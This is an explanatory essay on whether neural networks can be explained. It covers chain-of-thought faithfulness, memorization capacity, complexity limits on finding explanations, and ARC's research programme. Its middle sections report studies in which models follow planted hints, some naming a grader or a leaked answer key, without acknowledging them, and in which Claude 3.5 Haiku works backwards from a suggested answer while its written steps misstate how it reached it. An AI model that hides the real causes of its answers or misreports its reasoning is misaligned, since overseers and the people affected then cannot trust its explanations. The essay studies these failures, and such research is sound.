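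He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the limit on a problem equivalent to the cup problem, but restricted to moves that take an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible arrangements. Small transformers trained to write the arrangement after every move were right every time, even for 128 moves. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Networks trained to answer without text could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight.

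Networks trained to write down only some of the arrangements also did no better than guessing. The theory does not imply that they had to fail, since a network can easily combine two moves in one pass. Training probably failed to find a method that exists.

He and colleagues then erased the written reasoning of four open models before the models answered mathematics questions. The models clearly needed that reasoning, because their accuracy on a set of 500 problems fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 questions from AIME, an American school competition, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points.

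Other edits to the reasoning show how the models used it. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Given only the first half of its reasoning on the AIME questions, Qwen3-32B got 33% right, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the questions. The model seems to produce its final answer mainly by finding it in the reasoning and copying it. Because the researchers made these edits after the model had finished writing its reasoning, the results do not show whether it needed the earlier sentences to write the later ones.

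Even when a model needs the text it writes, that text may explain nothing to a reader. For example, a model could track the cups by writing a private code number for each arrangement. He and colleagues note that their theorems hold whether or not the text is faithful or readable.

The theorems also give no assurance about decisions that need few steps in sequence. Weighing twenty facts about a loan applicant probably takes few such steps, so a language model could settle on a refusal in its first pass and then write the reasons. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

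### Hints that models use but do not mention

Many researchers already treat chains of thought as explanations. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's real computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

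To test this assumption, researchers usually add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the model's answer, and then look for the hint in the model's reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

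Developers train newer models to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, the newest from early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that answer in response to one of the five hints that consisted of added text. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint:

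| What the hint said | Share of switched answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag in the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size did not explain the differences, since two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%. In some cases, a model may have switched to the hinted answer by chance, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint does not always omit a cause of the answer.

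Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge counted more things as an acknowledgement. The figure depends on how the answers are judged. A second method, which searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to three other models, gave an average of 82.6% for the same answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, it gave 98.9% instead of 68.3%. The tests show that models sometimes leave out a hint that changed their answer, but they do not establish a reliable rate.

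People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young thinks the models suppress the hint, but they may just be writing short answers that leave out most of their reasoning. Several leading companies now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which makes their models hard to compare with those in Young's study.

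Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and justify it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less but were still not entirely faithful.

### Omitting a cause or misreporting a step

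Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with false ones. A model does many things at once, so any short description of them must leave something out.

Suppose a language model assesses a loan application that contains a note from the branch manager recommending refusal. The model writes two paragraphs about the applicant's debts, never mentions the note, and refuses the loan. The note may have made the model examine the debts more closely, and the debts then led to the refusal. In that case, the text omits a cause but reports the later steps correctly. Or the note alone may have caused the refusal, and the paragraphs about debts had no effect.

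*Causal mediation analysis* can help to separate the two cases. The researcher combines each version of the application with reasoning that the model wrote for the other version, and measures the probability of a refusal. With invented numbers:

| Application | Reasoning text | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 10% |
| With the note | Written without the note | 30% |
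| Without the note | Written with the note | 60% |

The note's direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 points, and its indirect effect, through the text, is 60 − 10 = 50 points. Most of the effect comes through the text, even though the text never mentions the note.

Zaman and Srivastava ran this analysis on three small models and three sets of questions. A hint from a professor had an indirect effect, through the text, that was above zero for every combination of model and question set, even though the texts did not mention the hint. A hint that stated the answer in a data tag mostly affected the model's answer directly, while black squares marking the suggested option mostly affected it through the text.

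The researchers also replaced whole texts with three dots. Among texts that had failed the hint test, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases for many combinations of model and hint, and in as many as 72% for one combination with a larger model. The model had evidently been using those texts. The language model that checked for mentions of the hint was often wrong, but the results held when the researchers kept only texts with no hint words.

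Another of their tests is less convincing. They sampled many texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% in one model, which they take as a sign that single texts are incomplete. But if each text had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 texts would be 89%, while an applicant, who receives only one explanation, would have a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

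Written reasoning can also affect the answer and still misreport where a step came from. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (the correct value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755). Its attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. This reasoning would probably still score well on causal mediation analysis, because anyone who reads "0.8" and multiplies by 5 gets 4, with or without the hint.

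The researchers confirmed the problem by changing the suggested answer, and the written steps changed to match it each time. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, it calculated that the square root of 64 is 8 and kept to this whatever the user suggested. In that case, the graph matched the text. Anyone who can run a model can vary a suspected cause in this way without seeing the model's weights, but they have to suspect the right cause first.

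Deleting a single step is a less reliable test. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers removed the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. The model may never have used that line, or it may have used it at first and relied on a memorized answer only after the line was removed. A changed answer can also mislead, because the model may be reacting only to text that is unlike its own writing.

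Barez and colleagues say a faithful text can leave out most of what a model computes but must include every cause that was important to the decision. If the applicant would have got the loan without the manager's note, a text that omits the note is unfaithful, even if the model used every sentence about the debts. This standard suits the applicant because paying off the debts would not remove the note.

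## Are there networks that no short explanation fits?

Some researchers argue that many networks have no short explanation, or have one that nobody could find in a reasonable time. Their arguments differ in strength because each depends on conditions that a given network may not meet.

### How much a network can store

A program that reproduces all of a network's answers must contain, in some form, everything the network has memorized. If the network has memorized random data, the program cannot be short. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that short. The length of the shortest program that produces a string, or computes a function, is its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

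Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much random data a transformer can hold. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits of information and each sequence 704. A trained model's predictions can be used to encode its training data in fewer bits. For example, a token to which the model gives a probability of ½ takes one bit instead of 11. The total reduction in bits is the amount the model has memorized.

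As the researchers added data, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 35,700 sequences. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a billion weights could hold 450 megabytes, or 150,000 pages of 3,000 characters. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, and the rate depends on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 with random labels. Even at that rate, the model could hold about 33,000 pages.

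The argument works only if incompressible data fill the network's capacity. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized particular passages until their capacity was full. With more text, they memorized less of each passage and learned reusable patterns instead. A model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have stored the 31 digits, or it may have learned to multiply, which takes far less space than storing all the answers it can produce.

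A network's Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be much greater than the length of the code and data that produced it. Suppose the bank trained its credit network on 100,000 past loans, with 20 numbers for each loan and two bytes for each number. From those 4 megabytes of data, the training code and the random starting point, a computer could recreate the weights exactly, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. For a large network, this description is short, but it explains nothing, because a reader who repeated the training would only end up with the same weights.

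Conversely, a network full of random data can have a short explanation. A network that has memorized a telephone directory, for example, works by finding the name and returning the number stored with it. One entry is enough to explain one answer, and the whole directory is needed only to reproduce every answer.

### What a simpler model must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the network. Rao proves that if the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the network's by more than a fixed margin, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the network, so the network would be no more complex than the explanation. Rudin had made the same point informally, that a completely faithful explanation could replace the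 black box.

The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one error, and that error might concern an applicant who could not exist. How many errors a short explanation makes depends on the network. If a network refuses everyone with a late payment, one line explains it exactly. But suppose an application has 20 yes-or-no questions, which gives 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and the network's decisions are as irregular as coin tosses. An exact list of the decisions takes 131 kilobytes. For nearly all such lists, even a program that is right 75% of the time needs about 25 kilobytes, because there are too few shorter programs to match more than a tiny share of the lists that closely.

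Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This follows only if an explanation must imitate the whole network. The CJEU requires an explanation of a decision about one person, which is easier. Rao also proves that, for the same complexity, the best explanations of small neighbourhoods have on average no more error than the best explanation of the whole network.

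### How hard an explanation is to find

A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared how hard it is to answer questions about decision trees, linear models and ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs. One of these questions, which they call *minimum change required*, is whether changing at most a given number k of parts of an input can change the model's decision. This is the question behind a counterfactual explanation.

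For a linear model, the answer is easy to find. A program ranks the inputs by how far changing each one would move the score in the desired direction, then changes the top k. For a tree, the program works up from the leaves, counting the changes needed to reach each one. For a ReLU network, the problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed change, but a method that always found one quickly would also give fast solutions to many famous problems that have no known fast method.

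Barceló and colleagues proved this by turning one of those problems into a question about a network. Suppose a town wants to post guards at as few junctions as possible, so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. A network can have one input for each junction, 1 for a guard and 0 for none, and one unit for each street:

unit = ReLU(1 − guard at one end − guard at the other end)

Suppose a network checks plans for placing guards at street junctions. It has one unit for each street, which outputs 1 if neither end of the street has a guard and 0 otherwise. The network approves a plan if every unit outputs 0. If a plan has no guards, the smallest change that gets it approved is to add the fewest guards that cover every street. With 20 junctions, a computer can find this change by trying all 1,048,576 plans, but with 100 junctions there are about 10³⁰ plans, too many to try.

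This network can be explained in one sentence: it approves a plan if every street has a guard. The difficulty of finding the best change is therefore not evidence that a network lacks a short explanation.

Simpler models do not always make the search easy either, as these results show:

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would alter it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
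| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Probably harder than NP |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? | Polynomial time | As hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem | As hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem |

Finding circuits inside a network raises a similar problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the full network for one particular input. The problem is NP-hard and remains hard for networks with few layers. Many versions are hard even to approximate.

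Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest problems that computers can solve efficiently. One is to find a working circuit and identify a neuron in it whose removal changes the output. Suppose a program deletes 1,000 neurons in a fixed order, and the output is different once they are all gone. At some point, a single deletion must have changed the output. The program can find such a deletion in about ten runs by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit just before that deletion may contain unnecessary neurons, but it works, and researchers know one neuron that it needs.

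All these hardness results concern the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues reply that experiments with real networks suggest the practical problem is at least as hard. Yet Gao's team at OpenAI found small circuits in their sparse models, though without any guarantee that these were the smallest. For the bank's 20 yes-or-no questions, a computer could check every possible application, but a network that reads photographs has far too many possible inputs for that.

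### What the 2026 refutation changed

These results rule out a fast method only if certain mathematical assumptions are true. For the NP-completeness results, the assumption is P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that a computer can check but not find in polynomial time. No one has proved or disproved this.

A stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The hypothesis was that no method could solve every such problem in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ time, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that does so and also counts the solutions, with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time.

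*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation does not establish that P = NP. The NP-completeness results for networks therefore still stand. A running time of 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ can also still be enormous. For example, n ÷ log₂ n grows more slowly than n, but an algorithm with that exponent would take about 7 × 10³⁰ steps for 1,024 variables.

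The finding that shallow networks remain hard to search has weaker support. It assumes FPT ≠ W[1], which means roughly that some problems stay hard even when one chosen quantity, such as the number of layers, is small. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption (Demaine, 2014, *Lecture 14*). The refutation of that hypothesis removes this reason for believing FPT ≠ W[1] but does not disprove it.

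Someone can also design a network whose published weights hide a property from any efficient method of inspection, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

### Computation without a story

Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, has a different explanation for why searches for a readable program might fail. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can work out its outcome faster than by running every step. A standard example is Rule 30, which repeatedly updates a row of zeros and ones. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell's new value is its left neighbour's current value. Otherwise, it is the opposite of that value. Starting from a single 1 among zeros, the middle cell goes through 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without any obvious pattern.

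*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) connected this idea to training, using very simple models such as arrays of discrete rules. On this account, training tries many complicated computations and keeps one that happens to give the right answers, rather than constructing an orderly mechanism. Wolfram's company, describing the book version, calls machine learning "less about hidden design and more about sampling complexity" and adds that some of its successes resist explanation. If this is correct, there may be no explanation of why a network works beyond the fact that training selected it for giving the right answers.

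One weakness of this argument is that irreducibility limits how well we can predict a system, not how briefly we can describe it. Rule 30 takes one sentence to state, and the repeated tent map takes three lines. An ordinary feedforward network also has a fixed number of layers, so a computer can work out any single answer quickly. Irreducibility might make it hard to predict what a network will do over many inputs or many steps, but the network could still have a short exact description.

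Some trained networks do have short explanations. The small transformer that Nanda studied learned to add by turning numbers into angles, although nobody had designed it to. The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed almost entirely uninterpretable until Cammarata retrained the network with a better architecture. Wolfram could reply that addition is an unusually tidy task, and so far researchers have extracted whole programs only from networks trained on such tasks.

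It would be very hard to prove Wolfram right that a particular large network has no short description. No program can calculate every string's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a fixed set of axioms can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. A researcher could refute Wolfram's claim about a network by finding a short description of it, but a long, unsuccessful search wouldn't prove the claim.

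### Proofs that depend on an explanation

Jason Gross and colleagues tested whether understanding a network can shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they studied one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They aimed to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs.

Suppose a network is meant to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Someone who doesn't know how it works can prove it correct by running it on all 16,777,216 inputs. Now suppose a researcher finds that an attention head fetches the largest number and later weights copy it to the output. If this explanation were exactly true, 2,080 checks would be enough. Of these, 2,016 would test whether the head picks the larger number in each pair, and 64 would test whether the network copies each number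 correctly.

An explanation of a trained network is only approximately true and leaves out small effects. Suppose there are 64 of them, and each can raise or lower a score by 0.01. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and typically add up to about 0.08. But a proof that doesn't establish how they are related must allow for all of them pushing in the same direction, for a total of 0.64. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network is almost certainly correct, but the proof fails. Gross and colleagues call these effects "compounding structureless errors" and regard them as a key obstacle to such proofs.

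The researchers found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the network gives shorter proofs. Explanations that matched the network more closely also led to better guarantees of its accuracy. This gives a way to test whether an explanation is faithful without relying on how plausible it sounds. However, the networks had no ordinary layers of neurons, and the researchers could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies. They suggest replacing some worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens, to deal with the effects left unexplained.

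### Does striking behaviour always have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies AI safety, is looking for arguments of this kind. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were threes instead of 10%, Gowers would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

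The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which scramble strings of bits without sending two inputs to the same output. A circuit that scrambles strings of 30 bits has 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the scramble were random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

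Some circuits never turn an input that ends in zeros into an output that ends in zeros. The reason can be simple. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns those final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a hint about its structure. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this property has a hint of polynomial length that makes the program accept, but no hint makes it accept for 99% of random circuits.

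If the conjecture permitted no mistakes, instead of 1%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that whenever a problem in NP has no solution, a short proof of this exists. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. ARC's weaker conjecture is unproved, and ARC suspects that it cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics even if it is true. Some researchers do not share the intuition behind it. If it turns out to be false for a substantive reason, ARC may stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research programme.

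ARC applies the same reasoning to trained networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors on its training data than a network with random weights, and ARC argues that such a striking difference should have a reason in the weights. A network whose answers were as irregular as coin tosses could have no short description, but there would also be no success to explain unless those answers matched some data.

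The conjecture is compatible with the limit on length because a hint of polynomial length can be as long as the circuit or longer, so it could include a whole memorized telephone directory. ARC wants computers to use its explanations, for instance to estimate how often a model will fail, and does not expect people to be able to read them.

Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss the problem 99.9% of the time. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the aim of estimating such risks from the model's weights, without observing a failure.

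Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on a more testable goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as doing better than random sampling. ARC's *matching sampling principle* conjectures that whenever random tests can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, methods that look inside a model have already beaten simple sampling at estimating rare outputs. The team has since moved on to the theory of simpler networks with random weights, so the principle remains untested on the networks that ARC most wants to understand. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the search for such explanations "an ambitious bet". If the search succeeds, a bank could estimate how often its network makes a certain kind of mistake, but a refused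 applicant would still need a reason in words.
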